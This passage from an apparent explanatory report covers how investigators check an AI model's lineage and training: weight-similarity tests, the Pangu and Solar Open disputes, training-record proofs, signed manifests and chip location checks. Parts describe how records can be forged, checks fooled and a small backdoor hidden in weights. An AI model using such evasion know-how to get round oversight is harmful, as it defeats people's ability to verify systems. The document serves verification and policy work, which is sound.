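| One started from the other's trained weights | Not independent | Related |
| One was formally distilled from the other, from a new random start | Independent | Related |
| Both had the same random starting weights but trained separately | Not independent | Unrelated |
| Both learned from the same data, from different starts | Independent | Unrelated |

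These differences can change the result of an investigation. A company that distilled a competitor's model into a newly initialised one could pass Zhu's test, even though its model would be derived by Cisco's definition. Two developers who happened to use the same random starting weights could fail Zhu's test even if neither had copied anything. Zhang's experiment with four models shows that the link created by shared starting weights survives separate training.

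Cisco also limits proof of a relationship to checks of the saved weights, outside analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited, and developer documentation that names the parent and the method. A high similarity score is not sufficient by itself. Wide citation is a poor standard, because a sensational accusation can be widely cited and still be wrong.

### Nvidia's Nemotron models and country labels

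A publisher's country is a common substitute for this kind of evidence. Chang and colleagues examined this substitute using Nvidia's Nemotron models, which have a mix of Qwen, Llama and Nvidia ancestry. If descent leaves a lasting trace, the Nemotron models that started from Qwen should resemble Qwen models most.

Chang and colleagues used two methods. Cisco's kit compared the weights of 184 models, 37 of them Nemotron models. VAIL, a company that develops its own method of identifying models, compared the behaviour of 1,159 models, 46 of them Nemotron models. VAIL's method gives each model the same input, approximates the relationship between the model's inputs and output scores with a linear formula, and condenses that formula into a list of numbers. For each Nemotron model, the researchers then counted how many of its closest neighbours were Qwen models, out of 15 neighbours with Cisco's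 method and 100 with VAIL's.

| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. When Chang and colleagues randomly reassigned the models to groups 100,000 times, an order this clear appeared once with VAIL's data and never with Cisco's. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because several models are variants from the same series and tend to give similar results.

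The methods give different results for the models that Nvidia built from its own weights. Cisco's found no more Qwen neighbours than expected by chance, but VAIL's found noticeably more. Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could make a model behave like Qwen without inheriting its weights. Chang and colleagues suggest this kind of influence, but they can't rule out that differences between the catalogues or methods explain the discrepancy.

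Individual models also varied widely around these averages. With VAIL's method, the Qwen share for Qwen-based models ranged from 0% to 54%. With Cisco's, it ranged from 7% to 33%, the same range as for models built on Nvidia's weights. Counting Qwen neighbours can therefore reveal a pattern across a group of models, but it can't reliably identify one model's ancestry.

In its summary of the study, Cisco concludes that a model's publisher and country do not reliably predict its technical lineage. This is true of Nemotron, but Nvidia's documentation had already established it. The two methods add evidence that the link remains detectable after further training. Chang and colleagues chose Nemotron because of its mixed ancestry, so the study can't show how often country labels are wrong in general.

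The four researchers work for Cisco and VAIL, and each company supplied its own method. Both companies stand to benefit if customers decide they need technical checks rather than just a publisher's name. This doesn't invalidate the results, but independent tests would be more persuasive.

Country labels are still useful when a government needs to know where a company is based, for example to sanction it. But if the government is worried about hidden flaws inherited from a Chinese model, it needs to know which model the weights came from, because a ban on Chinese publishers would miss an American model built on Qwen.

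### The claim that Pangu came from Qwen

In July 2025 a group called the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of many parallel sub-networks. Developers can make such a model by "upcycling", or copying the layers of an ordinary model into the new structure and training it further. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argued that Huawei had upcycled Qwen while claiming to have trained Pangu from scratch.

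The method calculates the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values are spread, for each of four sets of weights in every attention layer, and tracks how it changes from the first layer to the last. The resulting curves for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, with an average of 0.927.

Pangu's score is less surprising because unrelated models also score well above zero. In a comparison of 12 models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family between 0.4 and 0.9. Two Qwen models of different sizes need not share any weights, so a score of 0.9 may be possible without copying. Pangu's score is still unusually high, but it exceeds the top of the Qwen range by only about 0.03.

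Twelve models also form 66 pairs, and one pair has to rank first. Judging whether 0.927 is unusual would require many more pairs of independent models, especially ones with similar designs and training methods.

Yoon and colleagues checked their method on models known to be related. An Nvidia model fine-tuned from Llama had almost the same curves as its parent, and a Qwen model made by upcycling stayed similar to the smaller model it came from. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also had similar curves in their feed-forward layers, a separate part of the model. These checks suggest that a derived model would score high. But the likelihood ratio also depends on how often an independent model would score as high, and a dozen models provide little evidence about that.

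The method also discards most of the available information because it reduces millions of weights to a single number. Pangu's weights are public, so a test that matches individual units could provide much stronger evidence for or against descent.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the accusation. It said it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and that it had used some open-source code and complied with the licences. A developer can reuse code and still train new weights from scratch. The dispute was not settled, and Zhang lists Pangu Pro MoE among models "of unclear origin".

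### Solar Open and the normalisation weights

A similar accusation in January 2026 was discredited within days. The South Korean company Upstage had entered its Solar Open model in a government programme that required participants to train their models from scratch. The head of Sionic AI, another Korean company, claimed that Solar Open was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by China's Z.ai. His main evidence was that the two models' normalisation weights had a cosine similarity close to 1.

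For most weights, which are centred on zero, this would be strong evidence of copying. Normalisation weights, however, usually all start at 1 and often stay positive. If two independent lists have the same average m and the same standard deviation s, their expected cosine similarity is approximately:

m² / (m² + s²)

If the standard deviation is a tenth of the average, two unrelated lists have a similarity score of 0.99. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them lowers the expected score to about zero. A tester can also calculate the same score for several models known to be independent.

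Other measures have the same problem. Zhang applied REEF, an earlier method that compares models' internal representations, to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which Meta and Alibaba developed independently. Some pairs of layers had a similarity above 0.9.

Upstage denied the claim and pointed out that unrelated models also have very similar normalisation weights. It presented records of its training run at a public session, and the head of Sionic AI apologised.

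## Proving how a model was trained

Upstage answered the accusation about Solar Open with records of its training run. These records can show what a comparison of finished models can't, including which text a model was trained on and which weights it started with. But developers write their own records, so a buyer or regulator needs a way to tell a true record from an invented one.

### What a training record contains

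*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the "proof of training data", a procedure by which a developer can convince an outside checker, the verifier, that particular data produced a particular set of weights. The developer's training record has to include the data, the code, the order in which the model was trained on the data, the seeds for any random choices, and the weights at regular intervals, known as checkpoints.

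A developer's record may describe training that never happened, or a second history that the developer constructed to end in the same weights. This is a particular danger when investigators are checking whether one model was derived from another, because a company that copied a model could present the copied weights as its own random starting point.

Choi and colleagues guard against this by taking the choice of starting weights away from the developer. They use a hash function, which turns any file into a short code that changes completely if a single character of the file changes. The developer hashes every item of training data and combines the results into one seed:

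seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the data items, and r is a number the developer picks, which allows several experiments on the same data. Public formulas turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data, and the verifier repeats the calculation to check them. To reach someone else's model, a developer would have to keep trying seeds until training happened to produce it. Choi and colleagues argue, without a full proof, that this would take an impossible number of attempts.

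The defence requires the developer to have the data before training on it. It therefore doesn't cover reinforcement learning, such as the last stage of Composer 2's training, because the model produces the data during training.

### Testing for recently learned text

The verifier next checks whether each checkpoint shows signs of the text that the model had supposedly just seen. Like Kuditipudi's training-order test, this check relies on models predicting recently seen text best, but the effect is much clearer in a checkpoint saved just afterwards than in the finished model. Choi and colleagues measure it with the loss, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts a text:

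memorisation of text d = average loss on unseen texts − loss on d

If a checkpoint has an average loss of 3.2 on unseen texts and 3.1 on d, its memorisation of d is 0.1. The verifier calculates how much this figure rises over each segment, the stretch of training between one checkpoint and the next.

To test a segment, the verifier counts how many of its texts rose by more than the median for the whole dataset. If the record gives the wrong data for that segment, about half of them should exceed the median. In a sample of 100 texts, a count of 65 or more would then occur about 0.2% of the time.

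A related calculation gives an upper limit on how much of the claimed data a developer could have skipped. Skipped texts would behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them would fall in the range that holds the bottom tenth of unseen texts for the rise in memorisation. If only 4% of all the claimed training texts fall that low, the developer skipped at most about 40% of them.

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens and saved every 1,000 steps. They also examined public checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The effect was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training, when the weights change less. The largest of these models had about a thousandth as many weights as Kimi K2.5.

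The tests take little computing. For each segment, the verifier calculates four sets of losses, each on a sample equal to 1% of the segment. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computing as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3% of the computing used in the original training. Re-running any of the training adds to this.

Memorisation tests can't reveal data that the developer left out of the record, because the verifier doesn't have that text to test. If the developer secretly trained a model on another company's code, all the declared texts could still pass. To find undeclared data, the verifier has to re-run the training and check whether the declared data produces the same weights. When Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared GitHub code to one training segment, the re-run produced weights measurably far from the reported checkpoint.

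### Proof-of-learning and its chain of trust

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced the idea of re-running parts of a training record. They wanted to settle disputes over stolen models, in which the rightful owner has the intermediate weights and the thief has only the final ones. In their scheme, the developer saves checkpoints and lists the data used at each step, then encrypts, signs and timestamps this record. The verifier re-runs the segments in which the weights changed most.

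Jia and colleagues designed the scheme to stop a cheat who wants to use less computation than honest training would take. That describes a thief fairly well, but a company hiding its use of a competitor's model might willingly use more. Choi and colleagues therefore set the stricter goal of catching any computationally feasible forgery.

Other researchers have since shown that forged records can pass the original proof-of-learning checks. Choi and colleagues report that their combined tests catch all published types of forgery, but they describe the tests as an opening proposal and don't claim to catch every possible type.

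Proof-of-learning has a useful rule for derived models. If training started from existing weights, the developer must also supply a training record for those weights, and so on back to a random initialization. Each additional record adds a chance of failure. If an honest record passes 95% of the time, three independent records all pass about 86% of the time (0.95³). Verification can also fail because one developer won't cooperate. Cursor could document everything it did to Kimi K2.5, but only Moonshot could supply the record of how K2.5 was trained.

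When a developer claims that training started from random weights, Jia and colleagues check whether the starting weights have the expected statistical distribution. In tests on two image-recognition networks, the weights stopped looking random after an average of seven training steps in one network and one step in the other. The check is good at spotting ordinary trained weights, but Choi and colleagues consider it too loose to stop someone who chooses the starting weights deliberately. They calculate the starting weights from the data instead.

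### How many segments to check

Re-running everything would cost as much as the original training, so verifiers check a sample. Suppose a record has 200 segments, ten of them (5%) are false, and the verifier re-runs 20 chosen at random. If a re-run always exposes a false segment, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − C(190, 20) / C(200, 20) = 66%

C(200, 20) is the number of ways to choose 20 segments from 200, and C(190, 20) is the number of ways to choose only true ones. To raise the chance of finding at least one false segment to 95%, the verifier would have to check 51 segments, about a quarter of the training run.

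Verifiers can check a long training run by sampling a small share of its segments. If a run has thousands of segments and 5% are false, checking about 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding a false one, however many segments there are. Those 59 checks cover 3% of a run with 2,000 segments and 0.03% of one with 200,000. The same calculation requires 59 flawless tests to show that a missile is 95% reliable.

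These figures assume that many segments are false. If only one of the 200 is false, 20 random checks have a 10% chance of finding it. This is a serious limitation when checking whether a model descends from another company's, because a developer needs to bring in the other company's weights only once. The verifier should therefore always check the starting weights and any sudden jump between checkpoints.

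The developer also mustn't know in advance which segments the verifier will choose. *SciCheck* (2026) has the developer publish a single hash that covers all the checkpoints from one pass through the data. A public random number, generated after the hash is published, then determines which segments are selected. *OVIG* (2026) likewise fixes the checkpoints before the selection, so the developer can't replace them afterwards.

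Under SciCheck, the developer may delete the segments that the draw didn't select, which saves a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, so 200 checkpoints would take up 400 terabytes, even without the extra data needed to resume training.

### Why chips disagree

An honest re-run usually doesn't produce exactly the same weights, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

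AI chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. This causes tiny rounding differences, which can accumulate because each training step uses the results of the previous one. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained in the same way on different types of chip can be about equally accurate and still give very different predictions.

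Jia and colleagues measured how quickly the errors build up by comparing them with the distance between two independently trained models. In the smaller of their two networks, the error was about 0.1% of that distance after re-running one step and 96% after re-running the entire training, even with the same starting weights and data order. Software settings meant to make calculations repeatable reduced the full-training error only to 57%, and they slowed training.

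One solution is to re-run only short segments and accept small differences. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the reported weights and the re-run weights by the average distance that the two runs moved from the segment's starting point:

relative error = distance between end points / average distance moved

If the runs moved 10 and 10.2 units from the start and ended 0.5 apart, the relative error is about 5%. The verifier must set a limit high enough to allow for unintended differences between chips, but any limit above zero leaves room for small deliberate changes. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour) that someone inserts through small changes to the weights.

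The other solution is to remove the differences. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a software library that performs calculations in a fixed order on every type of chip. The developer has to use RepOps during the original training. *Hawkeye* (2026) instead reproduces an Nvidia chip's matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor, and the verifier needs to know only which chip did the work. The tests covered individual multiplications of large matrices, which are the main operation in training but not the only one.

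### A model that anyone can check

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a complete language model using RepOps, a library their company, Gensyn, develops. Outsiders can repeat every training step exactly. OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion weights and trained on 400 billion tokens for about 28 days, using 48 Nvidia H100 chips. Gensyn released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

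Exact repetition needed more than a fixed order of additions, because chips also differ in how they treat numbers very close to zero and in the random numbers they generate from the same seed. Donaghy and colleagues made every chip follow the same rules, using those of the least capable chip where necessary. They also defined the order of the training text independently of the number of chips, so one machine can repeat a step that 48 chips originally shared. When engineering problems forced them to restart the run from a checkpoint, they could confirm that the repeated steps matched the earlier ones.

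The check no longer allows any tolerance, so a single mismatch exposes a false step, but somebody still has to repeat the step to find it. Most steps took about 28 seconds on 48 chips, so a single H100 would need roughly 22 minutes to repeat one, and a home computer much longer. Gensyn wants many volunteers to share the 80,957 steps. If they chose steps at random, covering all of them would take about 960,000 checks on average, so someone would have to assign the work.

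OPEN-1B shows that exact verification is possible for a small model whose developer publishes everything. Kimi K2.5 is about 600 times larger, and companies that sell access to their models rarely want to publish their data.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the evidence a developer has to reveal. At every update, its software adds a compact summary of the weights, data and other training variables to a signed chain in which each entry depends on the previous one. The software also repeats a random 1% of the updates during training. Afterwards, a verifier can check the chain and ask whether a particular text was in the training data.

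Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For a model with about 2 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The method detected undeclared additions to the data far more reliably than the memorisation test did. If each update has a 1% chance of being repeated, repetition alone would catch a single false update 1% of the time and at least one of 300 false updates 95% of the time. The summaries of the weights add a further check by making it hard to switch weights between updates.

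The fast version requires more trust, because it runs a disguised program on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter the program or copy how it works. That assumption is reasonable for a leaderboard of academic models, but a government checking a rival's models would probably want stronger protection.

### Checking a record without seeing it

A verifier who re-runs training normally sees the data, the code and the weights, which may be a company's most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running segments of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. The verifier would receive the result of the check without taking the files away.

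Cryptography could remove the need for a trusted place. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), existing systems can prove that a developer carried out each training step correctly on data and weights it had committed to beforehand. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one system, ZkAudit, that also lets an auditor query the hidden data later and get answers with proofs.

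Such proofs are very slow to produce. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that proving how a model was trained takes much more calculation than proving how it answered a question, because training also involves gradients, optimiser states and random sampling. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each update to a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, a trillion-weight model would need about 28 hours per update, and training takes tens of thousands of updates.

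Some proofs require less computation because they establish less. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes one that takes the same amount of computation however long the model was trained. It certifies that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. A copied model would reach that score too, so the proof doesn't help determine where the model came from.

Fine-tuning is a more realistic use because it involves fewer steps and often changes only a small set of added weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a check for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model. The customer knows the hash of the original model, the data and the settings, and verifies that the company started from that model and followed the agreed steps. This would establish which model was fine-tuned, but not how that model was made.

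### What a genuine record leaves open

A record that passes every test links the weights to particular data and a particular starting point. It doesn't identify who did the training, since someone who stole the model might have stolen its record too. Timestamps help identify the rightful developer if that developer published the hash of its record first.

The record also doesn't show who wrote the training text. If a developer distilled its model from Claude, an accurate record would contain Claude's answers, but re-running the training would confirm only that the model was trained on that text. A verifier would still have to find out where the text came from, perhaps using account records like those Anthropic described.

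A re-run is equally weak evidence of where a model was trained, because the verifier can do it anywhere. Exact reproducibility even removes a possible clue, because if all chips round the same way, the weights can't contain rounding errors typical of one type of chip.

### Signed files and bills of materials

Many developers provide much less than a training record. Grác and Ukrop, in *Unpacking AI’s black box*, an article for the software company Red Hat, note that the steps behind a model often have no documentation, or documentation that nobody can verify. Three kinds of signed document can improve on this:

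| Document | What a valid signature proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Signed model file | Who signed the file, and that nobody has changed it since | Who trained the model |
| Signed bill of materials | Who signed the list of components, and that nobody has changed it since | Who trained the model, or whether the list is complete and true |
| Signed C2PA manifest | Who signed the manifest, and that the files still match the hashes in it | Who trained the model, or whether the listed files really went into it |

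To sign a model, a developer calculates the file's hash and applies a private key to the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. A hospital can use this to detect whether a hacker has altered the model it downloaded. But if a company downloads another developer's model, renames it and signs it, that signature is just as valid as the original developer's.

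C2PA is a technical standard for attaching signed information about origin to digital files, originally photos and videos. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends it to models. The signed document, or manifest, lists a model's "ingredients" with a hash for each. A fine-tuned model should have two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning data. A developer can also give each checkpoint its own manifest that lists the previous checkpoint, so the manifests together show which version came from which.

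Tracing a model's descent would be easy if every developer followed this guidance honestly, but the signer decides which ingredients to list. A company could leave out the base model, and the signature would still be valid because it covers only what the manifest contains. C2PA lets developers add evidence about the software and devices they used, which could make a false manifest harder to produce.

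Even an honest manifest is mainly useful as a claim to check. If it names a published base model, a verifier can use a test like Zhu's to compare that model's weights with those of the model in question, without first searching several million public models. Someone who signs a false manifest also has a harder time blaming a misunderstanding later.

A bill of materials is a structured list of a product's components. Software companies already use them to find out which of their products contain a faulty piece of code. Grác and Ukrop describe two emerging formats for AI:

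- The Linux Foundation and the SPDX organisation have extended their existing software format. It includes the energy used in training but not the number of calculations.
- MITRE, an American research organisation, is preparing a more detailed format with partners including Red Hat. It is meant to cover compliance, security and reproducibility.

No format for documenting training has become standard yet. A developer who doesn't record the hardware, software versions and amount of computing during training may be unable to reconstruct them later. If another company did the fine-tuning, the original developer may never have had those details for that stage.

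C2PA points out that files in version 2.3 of the SPDX format carry no signature, so an attacker could change both a component and its listed hash. Signing the files solves that problem, but it doesn't help if their contents were wrong from the start. Grác and Ukrop write that most users cannot check whether a bill of materials matches the model they received. They suggest comparing the model's early layers with those of the declared parent, since fine-tuning should change them least. A large difference would be a reason to investigate, while a small one would support the declared parent without ruling out other undeclared changes.

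### Legal duties to declare origin

Governments have required lists of components, known as bills of materials, for ordinary software for some time. C2PA's guidance cites a 2021 US executive order that required them for software and services bought by the federal government. Such a list can include an AI model without showing what the model was derived from. According to Grác and Ukrop, some European legislation now also regulates the number of calculations used in training, a figure the SPDX format omits.

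That number could help show whether a model was built from an existing one, because fine-tuning usually takes far less computing than training a comparable model from scratch. A company that claims to have trained a strong model from scratch but declares very little computing would need to explain the discrepancy. But the company supplies the number itself, and could overstate it for the same reason that it concealed the parent model.

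South Korea's from-scratch rule went further, but even there, the public examination of Solar Open's training records came after another company's accusation. A rule can require a developer to state where its model came from, but checking that statement requires access to the weights or the training record. A buyer who wants that access should write it into the contract before training begins, while the developer can still save the checkpoints.

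## Establishing where a model was trained

Even a flawless training record doesn't show where a developer trained its model, so governments that restrict chip exports need other evidence. They can try to locate the chips, examine the paperwork, send inspectors, or look for traces that hardware leaves in a model's weights.

### Training, serving and the publisher's home

A company can have its headquarters in one country, train a model in a second and answer users' requests from a third. Readers can easily mistake a statement about one of these places for a statement about another.

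Z.ai's statement that Ox Alpha's test traffic ran on Chinese-made chips concerns only inference, meaning serving the model. According to Yicai Global, Z.ai called the test its first use of a Chinese chip cluster under heavy traffic and claimed that the cost per token was comparable to that of mainstream Nvidia chips, but didn't name the Chinese chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) reports that the newest GLM models it could analyse seem to have begun on Nvidia's Hopper chips, which is compatible with Z.ai's statement.

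The publisher's address doesn't show where a model was trained either. Some Chinese companies rent computing power from overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. Unemployment Labs cites a press report of about 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips going into Malaysian data centres for ByteDance to use. A model trained there would have a Chinese publisher even though it was trained in Malaysia.

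### Locating a chip by signal delay

Satellite navigation is an unreliable way to locate a chip. GPS can be accurate to about three metres, but equipment costing around $200 can fake its signals, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The signals also often fail to get through data centre walls (AI Frontiers, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

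IAPS recommends measuring how long a chip takes to reply to a message:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.

No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

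maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 ms, the signal spent at most 5 ms travelling each way, so the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that internet signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would still use 1,500 km, because a radio link can carry a signal at nearly the speed of light.

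The result is only an upper limit on the chip's distance. A chip in the next building could also take 10 ms to reply if the network is congested, the cables take a detour, or the owner deliberately delays the answer. Owners can therefore make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer than the speed of light allows.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, more than 2,000 km from mainland China. A signal from a Singapore landmark to a chip in mainland China and back would take at least 13 ms, so a valid reply within 10 ms rules out mainland China. A reply after 30 ms rules out very little, and it doesn't show that anyone has moved the chip. In Hanoi, less than 150 km from the Chinese border, a reply would have to reach a local landmark in under 1 ms to rule out mainland China.

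With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a more precise approach that estimates the chip's most likely position from past delays to each landmark. This is less secure than relying on the physical limit, because an owner with a private fibre line that is faster than the usual internet route could make the chip appear closer than it is. IAPS puts the precision of delay-based methods at 10 to 1,000 km, which is often enough to identify a country but not a building.

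### Checking that the right chip replied

The delay shows how far away the replying device is, but that device may not be the chip being checked. If a smuggler copies the chip's secret key, a decoy in Singapore can answer while the real chip runs in China. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key with laboratory tools such as focused ion beams.

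One proposal is to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences. A program makes a chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip. Before a chip is sold, the verifier records its results for many random inputs, then later reruns one of those inputs on the chip. In a trial with 24 Nvidia H200 chips, the method identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from one run, and every time from the better of two runs.

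Tee and Happel note that the calculation's timing must be consistent, which could be a serious obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who made it 1% faster would gain 29 ms, enough to hide an extra 2,900 km of fibre, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Guangzhou. They also haven't tested whether the fingerprints stay the same as chips age or change temperature.

### From a chip's location to a model's origin

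A chip's present location doesn't show where it was during training. If a company says that 2,000 chips in Malaysia trained its model from March to May, finding those chips in Malaysia in June doesn't confirm the claim. The company could have moved them there after training, or trained the model on other chips.

To connect a model to a place, a verifier needs location checks throughout the training period and a log of what each chip computed. The verifier must also be able to link the log to the published weights, for instance through hashes of the checkpoints. The verifier can re-run some segments of the training to test whether the log describes the real training, then use the location checks to establish where the chips were at the time.

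Monitoring the network cables around a group of chips is one way to get an independent log without relying entirely on software inside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) builds on proposals for such monitoring, including "digital perimeters" that commit a data centre to a fixed record of its traffic.

The verifier should also compare the located chips' capacity with the computing that training required. If the chips could have done only half of it, the rest happened elsewhere. Sufficient capacity doesn't prove that the model was trained on those chips, because they may have been doing other work at the time.

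### Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced a system called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. Customers install software that reports their chips' condition, and Nvidia can estimate the chips' location from these reports and network delays. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the company kept the system voluntary at first, then reportedly required it of Southeast Asian cloud providers that wanted official partner status.

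On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence system mandatory for all "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. According to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, the system covers more than 100,000 chips, and American export officials can use its data in audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply. Nvidia is also not an ideal choice to report missing chips, because it profits from selling them.

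The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported advanced AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they had credible information that chips had reached prohibited users, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

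In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed the measure. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include the measure in the annual defence bill. Congress had still not passed that bill.

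Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported in September 2025 that chip companies disliked the proposal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that year that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". If he was right, tracking would be unnecessary. The bill could also impose new compliance costs.

IAPS proposed a design in which owners prove roughly where their chips are, and nobody can monitor them without their cooperation. It also argued that reliable proof could reduce the need for bans on whole countries, which cost chipmakers more sales. Nvidia's own requirement makes it harder to argue that tracking is impractical, though a company can still object to a law that dictates how chips are tracked.

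Even if the bill passes, it won't establish where particular models come from, because its reported provisions cover where chips are but not what they compute. A Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia could train a model on them without any chip leaving its approved location.

### Sales records, inspections and informants

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compared several ways to check that exported chips stay where they should:

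| Method | Effectiveness rating | Important weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Sellers can forge papers or hide who owns a company |
| Remote video | Medium | The site can stage the scene or fake the footage |
| On-site inspection | High | It is expensive, and staff can show inspectors fake equipment |
| Random return requests | High | They require a register of chips and secure storage |
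| Signal delay | High | It doesn't work until someone installs the chip |

Sales records can reveal the route that chips took. C4ADS, a non-profit organisation, traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through regional trade routes and linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Bloomberg reported finding Nvidia's advanced Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, which made the servers, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, so the shipping record alone would have pointed to the wrong country.

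Inspectors can be deceived too. US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the conspirators replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas bearing copied labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs.

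They also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. As with false training segments, if 5% of a large stock is missing, about 59 random requests have a 95% chance of including a missing chip. A chip that arrives on time was probably nearby, but the check doesn't show what the chip had been computing.

Satellite images can show a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power supply, and its electricity use gives a rough limit on how many chips it can run. It is easier to find a large site from these signs than to identify a training run. Suppose each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, needs 2 kilowatts. The 68.4 megawatts that a Malaysian landlord took back from Megaspeed in April 2026 could power about 34,000 chips. A training run with 3,000 chips would use 6 megawatts, less than a tenth of the total. An observer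 could easily miss it among other work at the same site.

Informants can report what instruments miss, such as which customer rented which servers. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, credible reports would trigger a formal investigation within 60 days. The reward may also encourage weak accusations, so investigators would still need documents or hardware to support a claim.

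### Lessons from nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, combines many of these methods. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of its tools and looked for an AI equivalent of each. She discusses three in detail:

- A public database of news, company announcements, scientific papers and shipping data is highly feasible, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission.
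- Voluntary reports by developers, for example on the computing they use, are moderately feasible. Developers already publish some information about their models, but they choose what to include.
- Full lists of the hardware in each data centre are much less feasible for now, because they require an authority with the power to demand them.

Of the three, a hardware list would be the most relevant to where a model was trained, but it would still have to be paired with a log of what the chips were used for, because a chip that trained a restricted model looks the same as one that ran a shopping website. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can measure radioactive material directly.

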